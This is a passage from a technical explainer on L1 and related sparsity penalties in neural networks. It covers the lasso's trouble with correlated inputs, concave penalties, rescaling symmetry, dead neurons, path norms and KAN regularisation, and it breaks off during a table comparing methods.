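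Inputs are often strongly correlated, though rarely exact copies of each other. Zou and Hastie write that the lasso tends to keep one input from a correlated group, and that the choice is largely arbitrary. For example, a biologist would want to see all the genes that work together in a pathway, but the lasso may return only one. When there are more inputs than examples, the lasso also can't keep more inputs than the number of examples, which is a serious limit for datasets with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. Their solution, the elastic net, adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. The L2 penalty favours similar weights within a correlated group, while the L1 penalty still removes inputs that contribute little.

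The absence of a connection is weak evidence that the neuron at the other end is irrelevant. That neuron may carry as much relevant information as one that stayed connected, and a second training run might keep its connection instead.

### When L1 prefers an irrelevant input

Correlation can also lead L1 to keep an input that has no effect of its own. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, construct a simple case. Two relevant inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A third input is a mixture of them and some independent noise e, which also has variance 1:

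z = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e.

Suppose the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂. (Zhao and Yu use effects of 2 and 3, but equal effects simplify the arithmetic.) A model with weights of 1 on x₁ and x₂ and 0 on z predicts y perfectly. But one unit of weight on z supplies ⅔ of a unit of both x₁ and x₂, so it replaces 4/3 units of weight on the relevant inputs. Moving weight to z therefore lowers the L1 penalty in proportion to the weight moved. It also adds noise to the prediction, but the resulting error grows with the square of z's weight, so a small enough weight on z always lowers the sum of the error and the penalty.

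With λ = 0.1 and a training loss of half the mean squared error, the best solution without z has weights of 0.9 on x₁ and x₂. Its training loss is 0.01 and its penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on x₁, x₂ and z have a training loss of 0.015 and a penalty of 0.17, for a lower total of 0.185. The table below gives the best solution for several penalty strengths.

| λ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on z |
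|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

A stronger penalty makes the choice worse, and once λ reaches ⅓ it removes both relevant inputs and keeps only the irrelevant one. More data would not help, since these figures already assume unlimited data. The problem does not occur if x₁ and x₂ have effects of opposite sign, as in y = x₁ − x₂. A unit of z then supplies ⅔ of a unit of x₁ in the right direction and ⅔ of a unit of x₂ in the wrong one, so using z does not reduce the penalty.

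Zhao and Yu call the general rule the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant input, find the linear combination of the relevant inputs that best predicts it, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be +1 or −1, according to whether each relevant input raises or lowers the output. The condition is

|c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …| < 1

for every irrelevant input. The sum is the amount of weight on the relevant inputs that one unit of the irrelevant input can replace. In the example it is 4/3 when the effects have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs. Zhao and Yu proved that, apart from borderline cases, the lasso reliably finds the right support as the data grow if the condition holds, and does not if it fails.

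The condition is hard to meet when many inputs matter. With q relevant inputs, it always holds if every correlation between inputs is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), which is about 0.33 for two relevant inputs and about 0.05 for ten. Larger correlations don't always break the condition, so Zhao and Yu also generated random correlation patterns and counted how often it held.

| Number of inputs | One in eight relevant | One in four relevant | Half relevant |
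|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

In another simulation, they ran the lasso on 100 random designs with 32 inputs, five of them relevant. Some λ almost always gave the right support where the condition held comfortably, but rarely where it clearly failed. They also tried fitting the model without a penalty and deleting the small weights, which is the linear version of magnitude pruning. With plenty of data, the lasso chose inputs no better than this method, even when the condition held, but it seemed to have an advantage when data were scarce.

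### Correlated neurons inside a network

Zhao and Yu's results concern linear regression, but selecting the inputs to a neuron in a later layer is a similar problem. These inputs are the activations of the previous layer's neurons, which are all computed from the same data and often reflect overlapping patterns. If 50 of the inputs are needed, the guarantee requires correlations between inputs to be below about 0.01, which is unlikely in a layer of several hundred neurons.

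The input z also resembles a polysemantic neuron. Suppose one neuron responds to wheels, another to windows, and a third to both, with some unrelated activity mixed in. A neuron in the next layer that detects cars needs both features, each with a positive weight. L1 then favours a connection to the mixed neuron, although the other two would be easier to interpret. So an L1 penalty can steer a layer towards mixed neurons in the layer before it.

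This argument treats the previous layer as fixed, but training changes all the layers together. The network could learn less correlated features, which would make the right connections easier to find. It could also learn a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ without the noise, and a single connection to that neuron would be a real simplification. Shi and colleagues suggest that more separable features may explain why the later layers of their multitask networks specialised most, although the correlations they measured between neurons did not fall uniformly. The irrepresentable condition is a reason to check which connections L1 has kept, but it doesn't prove that L1 chooses badly in a trained network.

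### Penalties that shrink large weights less

Zhao and Yu trace the lasso's wrong choices to shrinkage. The penalty holds x₁ and x₂ below their correct weights, and z enters the model because it makes up part of the difference. They suggest a penalty that shrinks large weights less, as L0 does. Such a penalty would also distort the surviving weights less and could break ties.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) uses a distance-weighted form of the penalty log(1 + |w|) to train networks that navigate small grids. If two identical inputs need a total weight of 2, the L1 penalty is 2 however that weight is split between them. The log penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 but 1.10 for a single weight of 2, so it favours keeping one connection. Its slope, 1/(1 + |w|), is steeper for small weights, so if the two weights start out unequal, the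 smaller one shrinks faster until it disappears.

Penalties of this kind are concave: each further unit of a weight's size adds less to the penalty than the one before. Another is L0.5, which adds up the square roots of the weights' absolute values. Zou's adaptive lasso achieves a similar effect in two stages. It first estimates the weights without a penalty, then applies an L1 penalty whose strength for each weight is λ divided by the size of the first estimate (or by a power of it). The penalty strength is λ for a weight first estimated at 1 and 10λ for one first estimated at 0.1.

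The next table compares these penalties on single weights with best values of 1, 0.4 and 0.25. Each penalty has its own λ, chosen so that all of them remove weights with best values below 0.3.

| Penalty | Best value 1 | Best value 0.4 | Best value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| log(1 + \|w\|) | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0 |
| L0.5 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
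| L0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

The adaptive lasso also handles the example with z. With enough data, the first stage gives z a weight close to zero, so the second stage penalises it heavily. Zou proved that in linear models the adaptive lasso has the oracle properties if λ changes at a suitable rate as the data grow. In a neural network, though, the first estimates come from a single training run, and another run might give the same neurons different roles.

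*Support recovery without incoherence* (Loh and Wainwright, 2014) proves a similar result for certain concave penalties that stop pulling on a weight once it is large enough. Under some other assumptions, including that the relevant weights are not too small, these penalties find the right support even where the irrepresentable condition fails. If x₁ and x₂ can keep their full weights at no extra penalty, moving weight to z does not reduce the penalty. The result does not cover the log penalty, because its pull weakens as the weight grows but never stops.

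Concave penalties can create additional local minima, where training gets stuck. In linear regression, the loss with an L1 penalty is convex, so any minimum that training finds is as low as any other. The adaptive lasso keeps this property, but L0.5 does not. Its square root is infinitely steep at zero, so a weight at zero always sits in a local minimum. With the λ used in the table, a weight whose best value is 1 should end at 0.95. If it starts at 0, however, moving it to 0.001 reduces the training loss by about 0.001 and adds about 0.003 to the penalty. Gradient descent would therefore leave it at zero, whereas under L1 the weight would start to grow immediately.

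L0.5 is also less stable. If a weight's best value rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the L1 solution moves from 0 to 0.01, but the L0.5 solution jumps from 0 to 0.21. A slight change in the data can therefore make a substantial connection appear or vanish. Zou gives this as a reason statisticians prefer penalties without such jumps.

Giving up convexity matters less in neural networks than in linear regression, because their training loss already has many local minima, but experiments by Kolb and colleagues suggest that it still matters. They obtain an L0.5 penalty by splitting each weight into four factors instead of two. The table below compares the L0.5 results with the earlier L1 results, again as the reduction in network size at a loss of at most five percentage points.

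| Network and dataset | L1 (two factors) | L0.5 (four factors) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 486 |
| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 52 | 75 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 445 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 215 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 13 |

The milder penalty from three factors beat L1 on four of the five networks, but L0.5 did better on the two small networks and worse on the three large ones.

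L0 does not shrink the surviving weights, but it is the hardest penalty to minimise. Even a network with 36 weights has about 69 billion possible sets of nonzero weights, and the count of nonzero weights has no slope for gradient descent to follow. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solves this by making the count random. The method multiplies each weight by a gate, a random number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is nonzero. The penalty is λ times the expected number of nonzero gates. If three gates are nonzero with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty is 1.5λ, however large the weights are. The penalty changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can reduce it.

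The gates must also be able to reach exactly zero. Louizos and colleagues draw each gate from a continuous distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, then set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. After training, they fix each gate at a single value. In their experiments, each gate controlled a whole neuron or image filter, because removing these saves more computing time than removing scattered weights. The experiments therefore did not test how well the method chooses individual connections.

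## What the penalty does across several layers

The lasso results concern a single layer of weights whose inputs are fixed. In a deeper network, an input affects the output through a chain of connections, and the strength of the effect is the product of their weights. An L1 penalty instead adds up the absolute values of those weights. Training can therefore lower the penalty by changing the individual weights while keeping their product the same, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

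Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that even the lasso needs inputs on a common scale. A length in metres needs a coefficient 1,000 times as large as the same length in millimetres, so it incurs a larger penalty. Hidden neurons have no fixed units, because training sets the scale of their activations.

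### Rescaling a neuron

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c. Dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change, so the network still computes the same function. This property is called the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Networks with activation functions such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, do not have it.

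For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.25 has an L1 penalty of 4.25. With c = ¼, both weights become 1 and the penalty falls to 2. In general, let ‖u‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights and ‖v‖₁ the same sum for its outgoing weights. After rescaling, the penalty is

c‖u‖₁ + ‖v‖₁/c,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal. The lowest value is 2√(‖u‖₁‖v‖₁).

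At any local or global minimum of the penalised loss, each neuron's incoming and outgoing sums must therefore be equal, provided the penalty excludes the biases. Otherwise a slight rescaling would reduce the penalty without changing the training loss. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) uses this argument for recurrent networks and penalties on any power of |w|, and *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives the L2 version, in which the sums of squares are equal.

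L1 balances the weights into and out of each neuron, which makes a connectivity graph easier to interpret. Without a penalty, the same network can have thick lines into a neuron and thin lines out of it, or the other way round. But the balance also gives adjacent layers the same total L1, however many weights they contain. If one layer has a million weights and the next has 10,000, the average weight in the larger layer is a hundredth the size of the average in the smaller one. Removing every weight below a single cutoff will therefore tend to remove far more of the larger layer, even if its connections matter just as much.

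The weights are balanced at a minimum, but training may take a long time to reach one. *Synaptic balancing* notes that gradient descent without a penalty preserves the network's initial imbalance, so a weak penalty corrects it only slowly. Suppose the training loss is ½(uv − 1)² and the weights start at u = 4 and v = 0.25, which already have the right product. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 3,500 steps to reduce their L1 norm from 4.25 to 2.1.

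Imbalance also affects training. In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both computed the same function at the start, but one was balanced and the other was randomly rescaled. The rescaled network did far worse. Gradient descent greatly changes the small weights in such a network and hardly moves the large ones.

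### Why a few strong paths cost less

The same reasoning applies to longer chains. Suppose D weights in a row have the product β. Their L1 penalty is lowest when they all have the same magnitude, |β|^(1/D), which gives a total of

D · |β|^(1/D).

| Strength of the path (β) | One weight | Two weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.26 |

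Making a path 100 times weaker reduces the penalty by a factor of 100 if the path has one weight, but only by a factor of about three if it has four. Weak paths therefore incur a large penalty relative to what they contribute. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a version of this result for whole layers in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). For any function that a layered ReLU network of depth D can compute, the lowest L1 penalty is D times the D-th root of the smallest possible product of the layers' L1 sums.

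With two or more weights in a path, the penalty is a concave function of the path's strength. For two weights, it is exactly twice the L0.5 penalty on that strength. (Writing a weight as a product gave L1 earlier because theSquares of the factors were penalised, rather than their absolute values.) Suppose a neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 does a job, for a penalty of 2. If two neurons each do half of it, each needs incoming and outgoing weights of about 0.71, and the total penalty rises to 2.83. With four weights in each path, the penalty is 4 for a single path and 6.73 for two half-strength paths.

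Penalising the weights in several layers changes the earlier conclusion about ties. When L1 applied only to the weights on two identical inputs, every split between them had the same penalty. If it also applies to the weights that produce those inputs, using one neuron has a lower total penalty than using two. Gradient descent also tends to move towards using one. The gradient of the training loss on an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so the stronger of two duplicate neurons receives a stronger gradient, while the penalty pulls equally on both. A small difference between them therefore grows until only one neuron is used.

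An L2 penalty does not have this effect. The two half-strength neurons have four weights of 0.71, whose squares add up to 2, the same as for one neuron. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) shows that under L2 a neuron can be divided among any number of copies without increasing the penalty. L2 can still remove whole neurons, though. A neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight is like a factorised weight, so L2 acts on its overall strength as L1 acts on a single weight. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* reports that L2 leads to solutions in which many neurons have only zero weights.

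L1 also stops favouring one neuron over two that do the same job if it applies only to the outgoing weights. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) studies networks with one hidden layer, limits the size of the incoming weights and penalises the outgoing ones. Two half-strength neurons then add 0.5 + 0.5 to the penalty, the same as one neuron at full strength. The paper shows that L1 does not always remove redundant neurons in this setting, and uses concave penalties instead. Penalising both layers with L1 provides some of that concavity automatically.

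The formula for a chain gives the exact penalty only when paths share no weights. Paths in a real network usually do share weights, which changes the effect of L1 on neurons that serve several purposes.

### Local minima and dead neurons

Concavity can cause training to get stuck, as it can in a single layer. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro note that the loss of a network with two or more layers is never a convex function of the weights, even if the penalty is convex. For L1, the simplest case is a chain of two weights, u and v, with a training loss of ½(uv − 1)² and λ = 0.1. The best solution has both weights at about 0.95, with a total loss of 0.19. There is also a local minimum with both weights at zero, where the total loss is 0.5.

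If both weights start at 0.05, the training gradient pushes each up with a force of 0.9975 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The penalty pulls each down with a force of 0.1, so both shrink to zero. If they start at 0.2, the upward force is 0.19 and they grow towards 0.95. The dividing line is about 0.10. A single weight with the same best value and the same λ would grow from any starting point, including zero.

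This trap exists for every neuron and every positive λ. When a neuron's weights and bias are all close to zero, the training gradients on them are close to zero too, but the L1 penalty still pulls each weight toward zero at full strength. An L2 penalty's pull also fades near zero, so a chain of two weights can escape if the penalty is weak enough, but longer chains cannot. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) proves that zero is often a bad local minimum in deep networks with an L2 penalty, whereas it never is in linear regression.

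The timing of the penalty therefore matters. In the example, weights that start at 0.05 grow if λ is 0.01. Once they are near 1, they do not shrink to zero when λ is raised to 0.1. Applying the full penalty from the start can remove a neuron that the final network would have used, only because its initial weights were small.

A neuron whose weights and bias have all reached exactly zero receives no gradient from any training batch, so the randomness of SGD cannot move it away from zero. Ziyin (2023) proves this in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* as part of a general result about symmetries, and shows that both L2 regularisation and noisy gradients can draw a network towards such states. The proof does not cover L1, but the zero gradient comes from the network rather than the penalty, so it also occurs under L1.

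Ziyin suggests either adding a small fixed random number to each weight, which breaks the symmetry, or adding noise to the gradients. In an experiment with linear models trained on a series of tasks, those with a rescaling symmetry gradually lost their ability to learn, and either remedy prevented this. But a researcher who wants exact zeros has to stop adding the noise at some point, or it will keep moving weights away from zero.

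A ReLU neuron can also die, or stop learning, while its weights are still large. This happens when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is negative for every training example, so it always outputs zero and receives no gradient from the prediction loss. Only the L1 penalty then acts on its weights, shrinking them steadily to zero.

Sometimes the penalty revives a dead neuron instead. Suppose a neuron's only input is always between 1 and 2, its weight is −1 and its bias is 0.5. Its total is never above −0.5, so it is inactive. Once the penalty has shrunk the weight to −0.4, an input of 1 gives a total of 0.1 and the neuron is active again. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) does something similar deliberately, deleting negative weights from dead neurons until they recover. It also describes neurons that die early and stay dead for the rest of training, and notes that the large jumps made by adaptive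 optimisers can kill neurons.

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) measured how often neurons die in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A stronger L1 or L2 penalty killed more of them, with either Adam or SGD. Noise contributed too, but only when it affected live neurons alone, as the noise in SGD does. Gaussian noise applied to all neurons produced far fewer deaths. When SGD noise pushes a live neuron into the dead region, the neuron stays there because nothing pushes it back. Larger step sizes and smaller batches, which make SGD noisier, produced more deaths. Whether a neuron dies under L1 is therefore partly a matter of chance, so its death does not show that it was useless for the task.

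### One penalty strength or one for each layer

It may seem that a researcher could make one layer sparser than another by giving it a larger λ. In a fully connected ReLU network whose biases carry no penalty, this doesn't change the minima in the way one would expect. If the two layers of weights around a hidden layer have strengths λ₁ and λ₂, the cheapest rescaling of a neuron costs

2√(λ₁λ₂‖u‖₁‖v‖₁).

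When two layers have separate L1 strengths, only the product of the strengths affects the functions the network learns and which connections are nonzero. Strengths of 0.01 and 1 therefore give the same result as 0.1 for both layers, except that the first layer's weights are ten times larger and the second layer's are ten times smaller. For deeper networks, the equivalent single λ is the geometric mean of the layers' strengths.

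The scale of the weights still matters to anyone who removes weights below a cutoff. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for both layers, a cutoff of 0.05 removes a first-layer weight of 0.02 and keeps a second-layer weight of 0.3. With coefficients of 0.01 for the first layer and 1 for the second, the same two weights become 0.2 and 0.03, so the cutoff keeps the first and removes the second.

Ye and colleagues describe the extreme case of penalising only every other layer. Training can then make the penalty arbitrarily small by moving scale into the unpenalised layers, so the problem has no minimum. They add that gradient descent is a very inefficient way to find such rescalings. Penalising only some layers may therefore still produce sparsity in practice, but the result depends on when training stops. Using a single λ for all layers avoids this problem but gives no control over how the zeros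 are distributed.

### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which add another way to change the penalty without changing the output. Batch normalisation takes a neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over a batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. If the incoming weights shrink from 1 and 2 to 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted sum and its standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the normalised value stays the same. The L1 penalty on these weights falls by 90%, but the network is no simpler. The L1 penalties of two such networks are therefore a poor guide to which is more complex.

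In theory, the penalty also stops favouring sparse solutions. The weights can shrink towards zero in any proportions, sparse or not, so the penalty can become negligible for every function the network could compute. Because the training loss depends only on the proportions of a neuron's incoming weights, an L1 penalty of strength λ acts on those proportions with strength λs, where s is the overall size of the weights. If the weights shrink to a tenth of their original size, the pressure towards sparsity also falls to a tenth.

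In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) explains that noisy gradients make normalised weights grow during training while the penalty makes them shrink, so their size settles at a level that depends on λ and the step size. This size affects how fast the network learns. Weights that are ten times smaller have gradients ten times larger, so each step of SGD changes them 100 times as much relative to their size.

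Van Laarhoven trained an image classifier with an L2 penalty and found that combinations of λ and step size with the same effective learning rate gave about the same test error. When he reset the weights to a fixed length after each step, λ had almost no effect unless it was very large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) likewise concludes that L2 improves accuracy on new data in batch-normalised networks almost entirely by changing the effective learning rate.

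With batch normalisation, L1 differs from L2 because it can still set individual weights to zero during training. Kolb and colleagues made ResNets sparse, and ResNets normally use batch normalisation. But the amount of sparsity then depends on the step size and the noise as well as on λ, so a value of λ that works in one training setup may not work in another. Layer normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation across a layer's neurons, leaves less freedom to rescale weights. Van Laarhoven notes that it cancels a change of scale only if the change applies to the layer's whole weight matrix.

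One response is to penalise the scales γ instead of the weights. Ye and colleagues do this in image classifiers, where each γ controls a channel, the output of one image filter. When γ is zero, the channel's output is constant, so they can delete the channel and adjust the next layer to compensate. Because γ multiplies a normalised quantity, its size is easier to compare across layers. They set each layer's penalty strength according to how much memory a channel in that layer uses.

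*PruneNet* (2020) points out that training can lower a penalty on γ by shrinking γ and the offset while growing the convolution weights to compensate. It therefore starts from a trained network and holds those weights fixed. Both methods remove whole channels, so neither shows which individual connections matter.

Another response is to penalise only the relative sizes of a layer's weights. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide each layer's weights by their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) before applying L1. The penalty still favours sparse layers, but shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor no longer reduces it. A separate term penalises the product of the layers' squared norms. On MNIST, a fully connected network trained this way reached 97.7% accuracy, against 97.0% for one trained with L2. The experiments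 tested accuracy and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, but not how sparse the networks became.

### Penalising paths instead of weights

A path norm avoids the rescaling problem by penalising the products of weights along paths. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output, and adds up the results. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each path through it by c and divides the next by c, so the path norm does not change. For example, a single path with weights 4 and 0.25 has a path norm of 1, the same as one with weights 1 and 1.

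A network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs has ten billion paths. In a plain ReLU network without biases, the sum over all paths can be computed in a single forward pass, without listing them, by replacing every weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1 and adding up the outputs.

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses path norms for pruning. Its method scores each weight by the sum over all the paths through it, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. The method covers networks with pooling, batch normalisation and connections that skip layers, but not the attention layers of language models. The table below gives the time, in milliseconds, to score every weight once.

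| Network | Weight magnitude | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.5 | 14 |
| VGG16 | 1.4 | 61 |
| ResNet18 | 3.2 | 32 |

Path scores take roughly 10 to 40 times as long to compute as magnitudes, which hardly matters if the network is pruned only once. Using a path norm as a penalty would add a similar calculation to every training step. For comparison, running ResNet18 on a batch of 128 images takes 142 milliseconds.

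Gonon and colleagues pruned between 10% and 80% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and then retrained it. Pruning by path score gave the same accuracy as pruning by magnitude. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, magnitude pruning removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while path-score pruning removed the same weights as before. Ordinary training does not rescale networks at random, so the advantage of path scores may be smaller in practice than this test suggests.

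A path norm used as a penalty also behaves differently from L1 near zero. In the chain with λ = 0.1 and both weights at 0.05, the penalty's pull on each weight is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, well below the training gradient of 0.05, so the weights grow instead of shrinking to zero. But the path norm is proportional to a path's strength, so two half-strength neurons incur the same penalty as one at full strength. The path norm avoids trapping small weights at zero because it lacks the concavity that makes L1 merge duplicate neurons.

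## Why L1 is the usual baseline

Papers on interpretable networks often compare a new method with an L1 penalty, more because L1 is convenient than because it performs well. Ziyin and Wang point out that L1 is the preferred way to get sparsity in conventional statistics, but that none of the popular methods in deep learning uses it. A method that beats L1 has therefore improved on the simplest option, but may still be worse than other methods.

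### What makes L1 convenient

L1 regularisation adds one term to the loss and requires choosing one number, λ. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014) notes that ordinary SGD can train networks with such penalties, so they are easy to add to existing code. The architecture stays the same, and nobody has to know in advance how the task divides into parts. Liu and colleagues observe that most research on modular networks builds the modules in explicitly, which requires prior knowledge of the problem. For their four-input network, that would mean knowing beforehand that y₁ depends only on x₂ and x₄.

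Many newer methods also contain L1 as a special case. Liu and colleagues' brain-inspired modular training multiplies the penalty on each weight by the length of its connection in an assigned layout, and it becomes plain L1 when all the lengths are equal. The elastic net becomes L1 when its L2 term is removed, and the adaptive lasso does when every weight has the same penalty strength. Researchers can therefore measure what the new part of a method contributes by switching it off and keeping the network, data and optimiser the same.

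*Lasso Regularized Neural Networks* (Allerbo, 2020) compares plain L1 with the adaptive lasso on British air pollution data with 11 input variables. The penalty split a network with one hidden layer into several functions of fewer inputs, which were added together to give the prediction. The most complex of these functions used three inputs with the adaptive lasso but nine with plain L1, which made the plain L1 version much harder to interpret.

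### Sparse final layers

L1 is closest to its use in statistics when applied only to the last layer of a trained network. In most classifiers, this layer is a linear model that takes the earlier layers' features as inputs. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer with an elastic net.

Freezing the features removes several difficulties with using L1 in deep networks. The features, which Wong and colleagues standardised, keep a fixed scale, so no other layer can offset a change in the weights. The loss is also convex, and a proximal step produces exact zeros. Correlated features remain a problem, though. The features also come from a dense network and may be hard to interpret.

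One of Wong and colleagues' networks, a ResNet-50, sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories using 2,048 features, so its last layer has about two million weights. The sparse layer used only about 20 features per category, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. They also measured accuracy when each layer could use only the features with the largest weights, ten per category for images and five for text, and the table gives the results in per cent.

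| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

On the two text tasks, where guessing gives about 50%, the dense layer's top five features are almost useless by themselves, so reading only its largest weights would give a misleading picture of how it works. The sparse layer's top features account for nearly all of its accuracy. Places-10 is an exception, since the dense layer did just as well with ten features per category, and the sparse layer lost six points.

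### Networks that recover formulas

Some networks are meant to become a formula that a scientist can write down. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the equation learner, whose hidden units compute functions common in physics, such as sines, cosines and products of two numbers. If the only remaining path runs from x₁ through a sine unit to the output, with weights of 1 and −1, the network computes −sin(x₁). Every unnecessary connection complicates the formula, so sparsity directly makes these networks easier to interpret.

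Martius and Lampert used L1 for only part of the training. They left the penalty off for the first quarter, because a penalty from the start drives many small weights to zero, where they stay instead of changing sign. They then applied it until 95% of the training was complete. For the last 5% they removed it, held every weight with magnitude below 0.001 at zero, and let the others recover from shrinkage.

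In one experiment, the network learned from 1,000 noisy measurements of a simulated pendulum, with angles and velocities between −2 and 2. It found the correct equations and predicted well for values up to twice as large. An ordinary tanh network was equally good inside the training range but quickly became inaccurate outside it. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division to the available operations and kept the same three phases.

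Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) replaced L1 with L0.5 in *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, and smoothed the penalty for weights below 0.01 so that a weight at zero can still move. They report that L0.5 gave much simpler formulas than L1, but their benchmark compares L0.5 only with the random gates that Louizos and colleagues developed for L0. The next table shows how often each penalty led to the right formula in 20 runs, for five of the ten formulas they tried.

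| Formula | L0.5 | L0 gates |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 60% | 75% |
| x³ | 30% | 5% |
| xy/2 + z/2 | 5% | 95% |
| exp(−x²) | 5% | 15% |
| x² + sin(2πy) | 20% | 80% |

The gates did better on eight of the ten formulas, although they double the number of values to train. Kim and colleagues argue that one success in 20 runs is enough, because the right formula is far more accurate than the others outside the training range, so it is easy to pick out. Picking it out requires some data from outside that range. *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (2023) raises the same concern about another method of choosing between runs, which needs a few known points outside the range.

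### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In *KAN* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed a different kind of readable network, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). Each connection carries a learned curve instead of a weight, and each neuron adds up the outputs of its incoming curves. A person can recognise a curve as, for example, a sine or a square function.

A KAN has no weights of the ordinary kind, so its L1 penalty adds up the average absolute output of each curve over the training inputs. This makes it closer to a penalty on activations than to one on weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that this penalty was "insufficient for sparsification of KANs", and they added a second one based on entropy. If p is a curve's share of the total output size in its layer, the layer's entropy is

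−Σ p log p.

The entropy is 0 if one curve has the whole total, 0.69 if two curves have half each, and 1.39 if four have a quarter each. The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so only the entropy term favours fewer curves.

The evidence for the statement is an experiment with one formula, exp(sin(πx) + y²), which needs only three curves. Without the entropy term, the network kept many duplicates. One likely reason is that a KAN can avoid much of the L1 penalty. If a curve in the first layer shrinks to a tenth of its size, its penalty falls by 90%, and the next curve can keep its own output and penalty the same by responding ten times as steeply. The penalty then matters mainly in the last layer, where two half-size curves incur the same penalty as one full-size curve. In a ReLU network, smaller incoming weights require larger outgoing ones to keep the output the same, and L1 penalises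 both. The experiment supports the statement for KANs, but it is not evidence that L1 on the weights of an ordinary network needs an entropy term.

Later work has mostly kept the combination of L1 and entropy penalties. *KAN-SR* (2025), which uses KANs to recover formulas, penalises the size of the curves, their entropy and the absolute values of one set of weights. *PH-KAN* (2026) uses L1, entropy and a third penalty that favours smoother curves. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes L1 with an entropy term, alongside several newer kinds of regularisation. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead trains gates with the curves, so that the network learns which connections to keep during training rather than in a separate pruning step.

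### What a fair comparison requires

L1 is easy to add to an experiment, but it is also easy to set up badly. For example, this table uses invented figures to compare a new method at the best of many settings with L1 at three penalty strengths.

| Method | Test loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|
| New method, best setting | 0.012 | 60 |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 0.010 | 120 |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 0.012 | 40 |
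| L1, λ = 0.1 | 0.050 | 15 |

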